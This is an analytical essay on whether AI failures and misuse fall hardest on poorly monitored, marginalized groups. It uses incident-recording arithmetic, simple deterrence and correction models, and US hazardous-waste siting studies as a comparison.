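# Whether AI harms concentrate where monitoring and public attention are weakest

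## The question and the terms it needs

Most of what the public knows about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from reports that somebody chose to make, such as a victim's complaint or lawsuit, a journalist's story, a researcher's published test, or a company's disclosure of a fault. Public collections of AI incidents draw mainly on press articles, so they also depend on those choices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one such collection, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the collection probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It states that its counts "track who publishes" and do not estimate how common the failures are.

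Some laws require AI incidents to be reported, but they cover little of the field. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that have no mandate to publish them. Laws in California and New York apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

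So the record depends on which harms people notice, and they notice some more than others. Mengesha and colleagues describe two cases at opposite ends of the range. In one, a self-driving car is in a fatal collision and a regulator investigates. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. The credit case is hypothetical, and part of the difficulty is that a real one would leave very little documentation to cite.

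The question is whether people like those loan applicants face more AI failures and misuse than the record suggests, and whether harm is actually concentrated where few people are watching. These are different claims that need different evidence, and we need some terms to keep them distinct.

### Incidents, salience and marginalized populations

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, following the OECD's definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The definition covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, an AI *hazard*. The definition of an incident also includes a "circumstance or series of events",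 so a slow harm can qualify. However, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that both databases it uses define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in them.

*Salience* is how readily an event draws the notice of journalists, officials or the public. Economists and psychologists use the word in a related sense, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, trace to contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to what people remember, and prominence. Salience is therefore distinct from severity. A benefits system that wrongly cuts off a thousand claimants, one letter at a time, may do more damage than a chatbot that insults a celebrity, yet draw far less notice. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, expect press-based records to favour surprising and controversial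 events, and add that the press may reflect some harmed groups more than others.

A *marginalized population* is a group with little money, political influence or access to media and courts. If a group counts as marginalized because the press ignores it, then "the press under-reports harm to marginalized people" is true by definition. Studies can avoid this circularity, where their data allow, by identifying groups by something other than their visibility, such as income, race, language, age or legal status. Richards and colleagues come close with their category of "vulnerable individual", meaning someone harmed because of a protected characteristic. Their examples include poor people and elderly targets of scams. But vulnerability is a broader concept than marginality, since a child from a rich family is vulnerable but may have excellent lawyers.

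### From harms to records

*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a group could suffer harm, such as decisions a system makes about its members or conversations they have with it. *Harm rate* is the number of harms per unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues show why the two need separating. Between 2024 and 2025, automated vehicle crashes per million miles fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of qualifying crashes US regulators recorded rose from 537 to 1,021. The rate fell because miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million by the researchers' estimate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count of crashes is not an estimate of risk until somebody defines the opportunities for a crash.

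The unit of exposure is hard to choose, and counting a system's users will often give the wrong answer. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*). A person can also be exposed to a hiring filter or a police camera without knowing that it exists.

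*Recording probability* is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in a given record. Researchers can seldom measure it for AI, though fraud gives some idea of the scale. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organization. They also estimate that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the OECD's collection, after removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found three individual cases for that year, which they counted as four harms. Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because the estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and a bad reply does not necessarily lead to injury. Still,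 the gap gives a sense of how much can go wrong in private before anything reaches the news.

These quantities fit together in one line:

**recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors, as do Mengesha and colleagues, and both warn that a raw count mixes them. The line is bookkeeping rather than a theory, and it holds exactly, on average, provided that each harm enters the record at most once and every recorded harm actually happened. Real collections break both conditions. The OECD's software gathers articles about an event for four days, and a later article on the same event is likely to become a separate entry. The AI Incident Database, a public collection supplied by volunteers, accepts alleged harms and near misses. A death is also more likely to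 make the news than a wrongly refused loan, so two groups that suffer different mixtures of harm will have different average recording probabilities even if the press treats them equally. A sound comparison between groups therefore has to compare similar kinds of harm.

A *monitoring channel* is a way that harms become known, such as news reports, complaints, automated checks, or legally required filings. *Coverage* is the share of a group's harms that a monitoring system records through all its channels combined. It is close to what epidemiologists call the sensitivity of a surveillance system, which is the proportion of true cases the system detects.

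### Two groups, one misleading record

Suppose that a system makes automated decisions about two groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 600 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 1% |
| Harms on record | 100 | 6 |
| Harms on record per 100,000 decisions | 10 | 3 |
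| Harms that occur per 100,000 decisions | 100 | 300 |

An analyst who sees only the raw counts, 100 against 6, will hardly think about group B. A more careful analyst divides by exposure, as Lin and colleagues recommend, and gets 10 against 3. The system then looks about 3.3 times safer for B per decision, when it is actually three times more dangerous. Correcting for exposure is right but not enough, because harms to B are also a tenth as likely to be recorded, and the analyst can't see that from the record.

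B's recorded rate is 30% of A's, so the six records would imply equal harm rates if B's recording probability were also 30% of A's, that is, 3% instead of 1%. B is safer than A if the probability is above 3% and worse off if it is below. The six records are compatible with all three cases, so an analyst needs an *independent second channel* to choose among them. This is a measurement of the same harm that does not depend on the first channel, such as a survey of the people concerned or a re-examination of a random sample of decisions.

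The record can also be empty. If each of B's 600 harms had a 0.1% chance of being recorded, they would yield 0.6 records on average, and if harms are recorded independently, the chance of having no records at all would be better than even. Abraham and colleagues likewise treat a harm with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable reporting bias cancels out when one compares two periods. This is correct within one group, but it doesn't help compare different groups, because the dispute is about how their biases differ. The bias also may not be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insuring AI, describes how public attention increases reports, while routine reduces them as incidents stop being newsworthy.

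### Two claims and two senses of "concentrate"

The example supports two separate claims about group B: the record misses a larger share of its harms than of A's (99% against 90%), and B suffers more harm per decision. Either claim can be true without the other. If B's harm rate were 1 in 1,000, the same as A's, B would have 200 harms and 2 records. The record would still miss 99% of B's harms, but the system would be no more dangerous to B than to A. If B's harm rate stayed at 3 in 1,000 and its recording probability rose to 10%, B would have 60 records, and dividing each group's records by its number of decisions would show that the system is three times as dangerous to B.

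Proof of biased reporting is therefore not proof of extra harm. A group's harms may go unreported without being worse than other people's, which is easy to overlook because the harms in question are by supposition out of sight. Nor does a group's presence in the record show that the press covers its harms well. Richards and colleagues found that vulnerable individuals were among those harmed in 34% of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. We can't judge coverage from that figure without knowing about the harms that were never recorded, and the researchers warn that the database is not representative.

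Even if both claims are true of some real group, weak detection might not cause the extra harm. Poverty could cause both the harm and the weak detection, by leaving people with worse services and less access to reporters and lawyers.

"Concentrate" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the rate of harm or to the total. Group B has the higher rate, since each decision about its members carries more risk, but group A suffers most of the harm, with 1,000 of the 1,600 harms. Someone with a fixed budget who wants to prevent as many harms as possible may well start with A, while someone who asks whether the system is equally safe for everyone will look at B. Both senses are valid, but an argument that switches between them will go wrong, particularly where a small group faces a high rate. A group's total can also rise with no change in its rate, as B's would if a lender extended its model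 to more of B's members.

### Failure and misuse

AI harms also differ in whether anyone intended them. In a *failure*, the system makes a mistake. Jiao and colleagues describe how an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In *misuse*, a person uses a system to do harm, as the students in Almendralejo did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction between malfunctions and malicious use.

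The distinction between failures and misuse matters here because the two may respond differently to monitoring. A swindler can choose victims who are unlikely to complain, which a weapons detector does not do. Monitoring may still affect failures through the people who build, buy and repair the system, because they fix the errors they hear about and may hear less from some groups than from others. Misuse is also harder to count. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers do not disclose their activity and that failed attacks go unreported, so exposure is as hard to measure as harm. For scams, the easiest denominator is the number of US adults who can be reached online, about 249 million, which barely changes from year to year. The number of people scammers actually approached would be more useful, but no one has that figure.

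The line between improper and malicious use is not always clear. When two coders classified the same incidents for Jiao and colleagues, they agreed least where categories overlap, as these two do. A company that knows its system makes errors for one group and sells it anyway fits neither category well.

Reports of AI harm can rarely be compared with independent measurements of that harm. Research on pollution, crime news and hospitals has more often had a count of the harm itself, so those fields can help show how notice and harm are related. Whether the same relation holds for AI has to be tested, because a waste site stays where its neighbours can find it, while a model can make decisions about people who never learn that it exists.

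## Theory: how detection could affect where harm occurs

The probability that harm to a group is recorded could affect how often the group is harmed. A company that expects nobody to notice its errors may spend less on preventing them (deterrence). A company willing to fix its errors can't fix those it never hears about (failure to correct). A swindler may look for victims whom nobody will listen to (deliberate choice). In all three cases, weak detection raises harm. Poverty may also separately make people more likely to be harmed and less likely to report it (common cause), in which case better monitoring would reveal harm without reducing it.

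### Deterrence

Economists usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offences therefore fall when either the probability of conviction or the punishment rises. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine. Becker meant the analysis to cover all violations, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. It extends fairly naturally to a company that deploys AI, although the company usually chooses how much care to take (testing, human review, an appeals desk) rather than whether to offend.

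Detection often depends on complaints. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes two ways for a legislature to oversee officials. It can send out "police patrols" to look for misconduct, or it can wait for the people affected to sound a "fire alarm", which takes much less effort. Officials who expect an alarm may behave better, so the system can work even when alarms are rare. But it needs somebody able and willing to sound one. Complaints can also be biased, because clients protest when an agency refuses them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake.

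*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of having AI do a task falls much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. In the model, firms that deploy unchecked systems keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk, so it is in the firms' interest to skip the checks. If the model is right, firms would probably skip checks first where mistakes cost them least, including in work that affects people who rarely complain.

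### A small model of care

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. A deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system on people) serves one group. Without any care the system causes H harms a year. Spending x on care reduces this to He^(−x), so each extra unit of spending removes about 63% of the harm that remains. Each harm has probability p of entering the record, and the deployer pays a penalty L for each recorded harm. It chooses x to minimise its total cost:

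**x + pLHe^(−x)**

More care is worth buying as long as it saves more in expected penalties than it costs. At the margin a unit of care costs 1 and saves pLHe^(−x), so the deployer stops where these are equal. If pLH is above 1, this gives x = ln(pLH). The remaining harm is then 1/(pL), and the recorded harm is p times that, or 1/L. The recording probability has dropped out. With H = 100 and L = 1, the results are:

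| Recording probability (p) | Spending on care (x) | Harms that occur | Harms on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |

The first two rows each show one recorded harm, so an official who compares them by their records will conclude that the groups are equally safe, even though one suffers ten times as much harm as the other. In the third row, the expected penalty for taking no care is only 0.5, so even the first unit of care isn't worthwhile. This group suffers the most harm but has the fewest recorded harms.

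Similar complaint rates can hide large differences in harm. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared complaints with company lists of victims in nine US fraud cases and used the results to correct national complaint figures. Heavily Black communities complained only slightly more per head than communities with few Black residents, but their implied rate of victimization was more than three times as high. This does not show that fraud was common there because complaints were scarce.

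The exact tie between the first two rows depends on the exponential form. Suppose instead that care has diminishing returns and reduces harm to H/(1 + x). The more-watched group then suffers about 14 harms and the less-watched group about 45, but 7.1 and 2.2 are recorded, so the group with more harm appears to have less. Now suppose that 5 units of care would eliminate harm, with harm equal to H(1 − x/5)² up to that point. The groups suffer 0.25 and 25 harms, of which 0.125 and 1.25 are recorded. The less-watched group now has more recorded harm, but the recorded gap is tenfold and the real one is a hundredfold. In all three versions, the less-watched group suffers more. How the recorded harms compare depends on how strongly care responds to the expected penalty, which nobody knows for most AI systems.

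If only the product pL matters, a court could make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the multiplier principle. Under it, a violation with a 25% chance of punishment should carry a penalty of four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, defend extra damages for the same reason when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example, raising L from 1 to 10 for the group with p = 0.05 would cut its harms from 20 to 2.

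There are several obstacles to this. The court would have to know each group's recording probability, which cannot be inferred from the record. Some firms couldn't pay the larger penalty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns advanced AI, explains that an injurer with less at stake than the law assumes has too little reason to take care. However, it also notes that a nearly insolvent firm may spend freely on care because it would otherwise lose the money in court. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models abuse with several potential victims. It finds that when the punishment is large relative to the benefit of the crime, victims begin to base their reports on what they expect other victims to do. The reports then carry little information, and crime becomes likely.

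Investment in safety can also depend on who is liable for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers making the company that supplies a model liable alongside the firms that build on it. In that analysis, the extra liability can raise or lower investment in safety, depending on the form of the costs. In one case, the supplier passes the cost of liability on through higher access fees, and investment does not change.

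### Failure to correct

Weak detection can raise harm even if the developer is conscientious. Suppose a fault continues until somebody notices it, and the chance that somebody notices it in any given month is q. The fault then lasts 1/q months on average, which is 2 months if q is 50% and 20 months if q is 5%.

Suppose a fault causes repeated harms, each with probability p of being reported to the developer, who repairs the fault at the first report. On average, 1/p harms occur up to and including the one reported. That is 2 harms if p = 0.5 and 20 if p = 0.05, with one report in each case. The deterrence model gives the same figures, although this developer never weighs a penalty against a cost. Equal report counts with a tenfold gap in harm are therefore not evidence that a company has been cynical.

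Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measured reporting delays for fallen trees and other street problems, using about 223,000 requests that New Yorkers made to the city's parks department between 2017 and 2020. Because the exact time a branch fell is unknown, they estimated the delays from duplicate reports. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of later reports shows how quickly people in that area tend to report. If reports arrive at a steady average rate, the expected delay before the first one is one divided by that rate.

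For hazardous trees of the same size and condition, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster, but so did areas with more Hispanic residents, though only slightly, and the poverty rate made no clear difference. Slow reporting explained only part of the delay before repair. The most dangerous cases typically took about 2 days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to act.

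Trees are an easy case because many strangers walk past the same one. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. An AI system's wrong decision about someone's benefits is more like the bed bugs, because the claimant may be the only person to see it, and may not realise that it is a mistake or that other people have received the same letter.

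### Deliberate choice

Besides deterring some harm, the risk of being caught can affect whom someone deliberately chooses to harm. Suppose that a fraudster can take $100 from either of two people and would pay a $1,000 penalty if caught. If a complaint from the first person would lead to a penalty 5% of the time, and one from the second 1% of the time, the expected profit is $50 from the first and $90 from the second. The fraudster will prefer the second person, even without any prejudice against them. Organisations can choose places in a similar way, for example by trying out an intrusive system where they expect little protest. Researchers on hazardous waste call this the path of least resistance.

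Offenders may also prevent reports through intimidation. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) models an official who can threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to have reported misconduct. If the authorities act promptly on every report, the official can easily work out who made it, and the threat becomes effective. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the result "silent corruption", in which nobody complains because complaining is dangerous. They propose that the authorities make the link between reports and interventions less predictable, so that an investigation does not reveal who made the report. An employer who uses AI to watch workers whose visas depend on the job would have the same kind of power to deter them from complaining.

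If offenders choose their victims in this way, protecting one group may move harm to another. Total harm falls only if the remaining targets are less attractive or harder to reach. Cheap automation might also give fraudsters less reason to choose, because they could write convincingly to everyone.

### Common cause

A poor municipality may buy a cheap, badly tested system to decide on housing applications, and the applicants may be unable to afford lawyers. A model has less to learn from in a language with little written material online, and speakers of that language may also have few newspapers that cover technology. In these examples, the people who are badly served also struggle to make their complaints heard, but the developer isn't exploiting that and might not behave differently if their complaints were heard.

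Small disadvantages at each stage of reporting can compound into a large difference in how many harms are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe four conditions for an incident to reach a public database: the harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, and the record must reach someone who will report it. Their judgment, rather than a measurement, is that biases multiply across these stages and that marginalised or remote populations are among the least likely to appear. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a group's harms had an 80% chance of passing each stage, 41% would be recorded. With a 40% chance at each stage, under 3% would be.

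Two of Raval's fraud cases may involve a common cause. The victims had applied for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers must repay quickly. In majority-Black postcodes, the share of residents who became victims was 162% above the national average in one case and 185% above it in the other. A need for credit brought people into contact with the fraud, and that alone could explain the difference. But it doesn't rule out that the fraudsters also expected few complaints.

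### Reasons to expect no concentration

People who seldom use AI have fewer occasions to be harmed by it. This is a good reason to expect less total harm, though not a lower rate of harm, among groups with little money or poor internet access. But *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the people harmed in recorded AI incidents are often not users. Low use can also make a fault last longer. If each harm has a 5% chance of being reported to the developer, 20 harms occur on average by the time of the first report, whatever the size of the group. A group that suffers 100 such harms a month reaches 20 in about six days, while a group that suffers one a month takes 20 months, and its 20 harms fall on far fewer people.

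Criminals also consider how much they can take. In the example of the fraudster, if the better-protected person had $200 to take instead of $100, the expected profit would be $150, and that person would become the preferred target despite the greater risk. Raval's cases give this some support. A business-coaching scheme that cost its victims between $1,600 and $8,000 each had a victim rate 22% below average in majority-Black postcodes. However, two other schemes with average losses above $2,000 had rates there close to the national average, so wealth does not fully explain the pattern either. Disadvantaged communities also do not always complain less. Raval (2020), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found more complaints per head in richer and better-educated communities, but also in heavily Black ones, and fewer in heavily Hispanic ones.

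A stronger argument, more specific to AI, is that the same AI model often serves everyone. If a fault affects both a closely watched group and a neglected one, it will be detected through the first group, and the repair will help both. With monthly detection chances of 50% and 5%, a shared fault lasts about 1.9 months on average, while a fault confined to the neglected group lasts 20. Deterrence also protects the neglected group when both groups share a system. If the deployer in the small model must choose a single level of care for two groups of equal size, with recording probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, each group suffers about 1.8 harms, whereas the neglected group would suffer 20 if the deployer chose its level of care separately.

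This protection applies only to the extent that different groups of users face the same faults and receive the same care. Complaints from English speakers won't reveal an error that occurs only in Amharic, and a developer may tailor a fix to the cases it has seen. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. Companies can therefore fix such faults once they know of them, but in that case auditors had looked for differences between groups.

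Finally, attention may not lead to action. In the small model, if L were 0.01 instead of 1, the deployer would take no care for any group, and every group would suffer 100 harms however closely the deployer was watched. Penalties can also differ between groups that complain equally. Public Citizen's *Study finds companies treated lower-income and African-American consumers who complained to CFPB* reports research by Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Poorer and African American postcodes sent in as many complaints as better-off ones, but their complaints were 30% less likely to end with the company paying money back. For AI, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies revised their warnings to investors in response to only 1% of 1,901 incidents. This is weak evidence of inaction, since a company can repair a system without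 telling its shareholders.

### What would separate the mechanisms

All four mechanisms can produce the same pattern at a single point in time, with more harm where fewer people are watching. They differ in what should happen if monitoring of a neglected group improves and nothing else changes.

| Mechanism | Expected effect on harm |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Falls as soon as deployers expect penalties, perhaps before anyone records a harm |
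| Failure to correct | Falls once faults come to light, though new faults arise as often as before |
| Deliberate choice | Falls for this group and may rise for others who remain unwatched |
| Common cause | Stays the same, while recorded harm rises |

Testing this requires a way to measure harm that does not depend on the monitoring itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so their own counts can rise while their systems get safer. Research on policing has the same problem. *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All* (Vollaard and Hamed, 2012) compared police records with a survey of victims in 21 areas of England and Wales. The two sources gave similar estimates of the effect of extra police on property crime. For violent crime, police records greatly understated the benefit, because extra police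 reduced violence but also increased the share of it that police recorded.

Monitoring also rarely changes without other things changing too. New inspectorates tend to come with new rules and money, and officials often send inspectors where harm is already growing, which can make inspection look ineffective or even harmful. The most informative cases are those where monitoring changes for an unrelated reason, such as when a pollution monitor runs on a fixed timetable or a local newspaper closes because its owner is in debt. If harm moves in such a case, a common cause cannot fully explain the pattern. If harm does not move, a common cause may be the right explanation, or people may have noticed the harm but nobody with the power to stop it acted.

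## Hazardous waste siting studies

Researchers can test whether harm falls on people who are badly placed to object more easily for hazardous waste than for software. A hazardous waste facility has an address and usually a known opening date, and census records describe who lived nearby at the time. American researchers have used such records to look for *disparate siting*, the disproportionate placing of hazardous facilities in neighbourhoods that were already poor or non-white. One explanation is the path of least resistance, in which companies and officials choose places where they expect little protest.

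### Early counts of who lived near waste

The issue became national because of a landfill in Warren County, North Carolina. In 1978, polluters illegally dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of the state's roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, where most residents were Black. Protests there in 1982 led to more than 500 arrests and to an inquiry by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress.

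GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) covered eight southeastern states and found four hazardous waste landfills that were not attached to an industrial plant. The census areas containing them were 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% Black, in states that were between 22% and 30% Black. In each area, at least 26% of residents were below the poverty line.

The United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) extended the count to the whole country. Minorities made up an average of 12% of the population in communities without a commercial hazardous waste facility, 24% in communities with one, and 38% in communities with two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted facility locations better than any other variable the commission tested. Three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community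 with an abandoned waste site, but so did more than half of the whole population.

Both reports described populations at a single point in time. GAO stated that it had not determined why the four sites were chosen or who lived there when the landfills opened. A neighbourhood that is 40% non-white today may have been so when its facility arrived, or it may have been 10% non-white and changed because the smell and falling house prices drove out people who could afford to leave, and people who needed cheap housing moved in. The current residents carry an unequal burden in either case, but their weak position can have attracted the facility only if they lived there before it arrived.

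### Two ways to count the neighbours

The results of this research depend heavily on how researchers define a facility's neighbours. The *unit-hazard coincidence* method compares the population of the census tract or postcode that contains the facility with the population of all those without one. A *distance-based* method draws a circle around the facility and counts everyone inside it. If only part of a tract falls inside the circle, researchers usually count the same fraction of its residents, so a tract with 3,000 people and 30% of its land inside the circle contributes 900. This assumes that people are spread evenly across the tract, which is crude but generally better than counting all of them or none.

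Comparing census tracts that host a hazardous waste facility with tracts that don't can mislead, because facilities are often near a tract's edge. Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, report that 49% of US hazardous waste facilities are within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary and 71% within half a mile. The comparison group then includes people who live just across the boundary from a facility. They tend to resemble the people on the facility's side, so including them shrinks the measured disparity. Host tracts also range from less than 0.1 to more than 7,500 square miles, and in the largest of them most residents may live far from the facility.

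GAO's figures for the landfill in Sumter County, South Carolina, illustrate the problem. Its census area was 38% Black in a county that was 44% Black, so it looks like the exception among the four landfills. But the three other areas with borders within about four miles were 92%, 74% and 69% Black, and all four areas together were 65% Black. Adding neighbouring areas can also reduce the disparity, as at the landfill in Chester County, South Carolina, where it lowers the Black share from 52% to 41%.

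Differences in method may explain why studies that followed neighbourhoods over time reached conflicting results. *Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) describes two national studies that defined the affected neighbourhood as the census tract containing a facility. Oakes and colleagues (1996) found no systematic siting in minority or poor communities. Been and Gupta (1997) found none in Black communities, but found some evidence that facilities went to disproportionately Hispanic tracts in 1970. In contrast, Pastor and colleagues (2001) used distances of a quarter of a mile and one mile from facilities in Los Angeles County, and found that new facilities went disproportionately to minority areas. They found no evidence that minority residents moved towards the facilities afterwards.

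Other differences between the studies may matter. Oakes and colleagues compared host tracts with other tracts that had many industrial jobs. That is reasonable if the question is which of several industrial districts gets a facility, but it leaves out any discrimination that determined who lived in those districts. Shaikh and Loomis (1999) used host postcodes in Denver and still found disparate siting, but race mostly stopped mattering once they controlled for residents' social and economic position. Because the national studies had used host tracts and the distance-based studies were local, nobody could tell whether method or geographic scope caused the disagreement.

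### 319 facilities, before and after

To settle this, Mohai and Saha applied both methods to the same national set of facilities in a companion 2015 study, also called *Which came first, people or pollution?* It covers 319 commercial hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995 and were still operating in 1999. They sorted the facilities into six groups by opening date and used the census closest to the opening to compare people living within 3 km with everyone farther away.

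Within circles drawn around the new facilities, the white share of the population was lower than elsewhere in all six periods. In the host tracts, the census tracts that contain the facilities, the white share differed only slightly from elsewhere and was sometimes higher. Both methods used the same facilities and censuses, so the different results came from the method alone.

Mohai and Saha then estimated the odds that a tract lay near a new facility, controlling for property values, education and occupations. The table uses their coefficients to show how those odds differ when a group's share of a tract's population is ten percentage points higher. The conversion assumes that shares run from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients implies.

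| Opened | Facilities | Black share | Hispanic share | Asian and Pacific Islander share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 26 | −13% | +12% | not estimated |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | −5% | no clear effect | not estimated |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | +8% | +20% | +35% |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | +21% | +22% | no clear effect |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | no clear effect | +18% | +43% |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | +45% |

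Some of these effects are large between tracts whose populations differ greatly in makeup. The odds of a hazardous waste facility opening between 1981 and 1985 were nearly seven times as high in an entirely Black tract as in an otherwise similar tract with no Black residents.

Mohai and Saha conclude that racial disparities were independent of property values and other socioeconomic characteristics throughout the 30 years. Their estimates support this better for 1976 to 1990 than for the earlier years. In 1971–1975, no group's share of the population predicted more facilities after they controlled for the other variables. The tests may also overstate the certainty of the results, because a single siting decision can put several tracts into the "near" category.

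The study also found that the white share of the nearby population kept falling after the facilities opened. Around facilities that opened from 1976 onwards, this change was already under way before they arrived, so the later decline does not by itself show that the facilities drove white residents away. White residents were leaving and Hispanic and Asian residents were moving in, while the number of Black residents changed little in most periods.

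A facility can't have started a trend that began before it opened, though it may have sped up or slowed the trend. After 1980, white residents began leaving faster around facilities that opened in the late 1970s, but more slowly around those that opened in the early 1980s. It is unclear whether facilities that opened before 1976 started or changed the trend, because the earliest census in the study is from 1970 and there is no earlier trend to compare.

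Mohai and Saha suggest that neighbourhoods in transition attract facilities because residents who have recently arrived or are about to leave have weaker ties and fewer local organisations through which to resist. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure those ties.

### Michigan before and after public opposition

Saha and Mohai (2005), in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, come closest to showing whether hazards go to other communities when some start to object, because their study of Michigan reaches back to a time when hardly anyone objected. They traced 23 commercial hazardous waste facilities operating in 1989, the oldest dating from 1948. They compared residents within one mile of the facilities with those in the rest of the same metropolitan area or, for facilities outside metropolitan areas, the rest of the same county.

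Before 1970, local officials approved hazardous waste facilities much as they approved any other industrial building, and residents rarely protested. Opposition grew during the 1970s and became widespread after Love Canal, a residential neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste, made the news at the end of the decade. The early protest groups were mostly white and middle class. White working-class communities followed, and a broad movement among people of colour emerged only in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

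Saha and Mohai predicted that siting would show no disparity before 1970, some in the 1970s and more in the 1980s. The table gives their figures from the census at the start of each decade. Incomes and house values are averages within one mile of a site, relative to those farther away.

| Decade of siting | Facilities | Non-white share within one mile | Non-white share farther away | Family income | House values |
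|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2 | under 1% | 12% | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| 1960s | 5 | about 1% | 14% | 4% lower | 10% lower |
| 1970s | 8 | 46% | 16% | 23% lower | 37% lower |
| 1980s | 8 | 53% | 22% | 38% lower | 52% lower |

Before 1970, the people living near new facilities were almost all white and had ordinary incomes. Their neighbourhoods were often thriving, and the number of homes near the 1960s facilities grew by 47% during that decade, compared with 15% elsewhere. Near the 1980s facilities, the number of homes fell by 24% in ten years. The growth of Michigan's non-white population cannot account for the reversal, since the non-white share farther away rose only from 12% to 22%. The gaps in income and house values widened between the 1970s and the 1980s, but the racial gap narrowed slightly, contrary to prediction, with the non-white share near new facilities falling from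 2.9 to 2.4 times the share elsewhere. Saha and Mohai note that this narrowing would fit with minority communities starting to organise.

If their explanation is right, the opposition protected some neighbourhoods partly by sending facilities to others. Michigan law may have contributed. In 1979 the state moved siting decisions from local government to a state agency, which invited public comment only after it had issued a draft permit. The procedure was open to everyone, but it most helped communities that could afford lawyers and technical experts, because they could still delay a project until the company looked elsewhere.

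The study measures where facilities went, not how much harm they did, and public concern also led to new safety rules for facilities. The finding therefore does not show that concern made poor neighbourhoods worse off overall.

With only 23 facilities, two of them from the 1950s, the study can't establish the cause. Saha and Mohai infer the effect of opposition from its timing and don't measure opposition at each site. During the same years, Detroit was also losing factories, white residents and homes. Only one of the seven facilities from before 1970 was within the city limits, compared with five of the eight from the 1980s. A company that wanted cheap industrial land might have chosen a site in the city even if nobody had protested.

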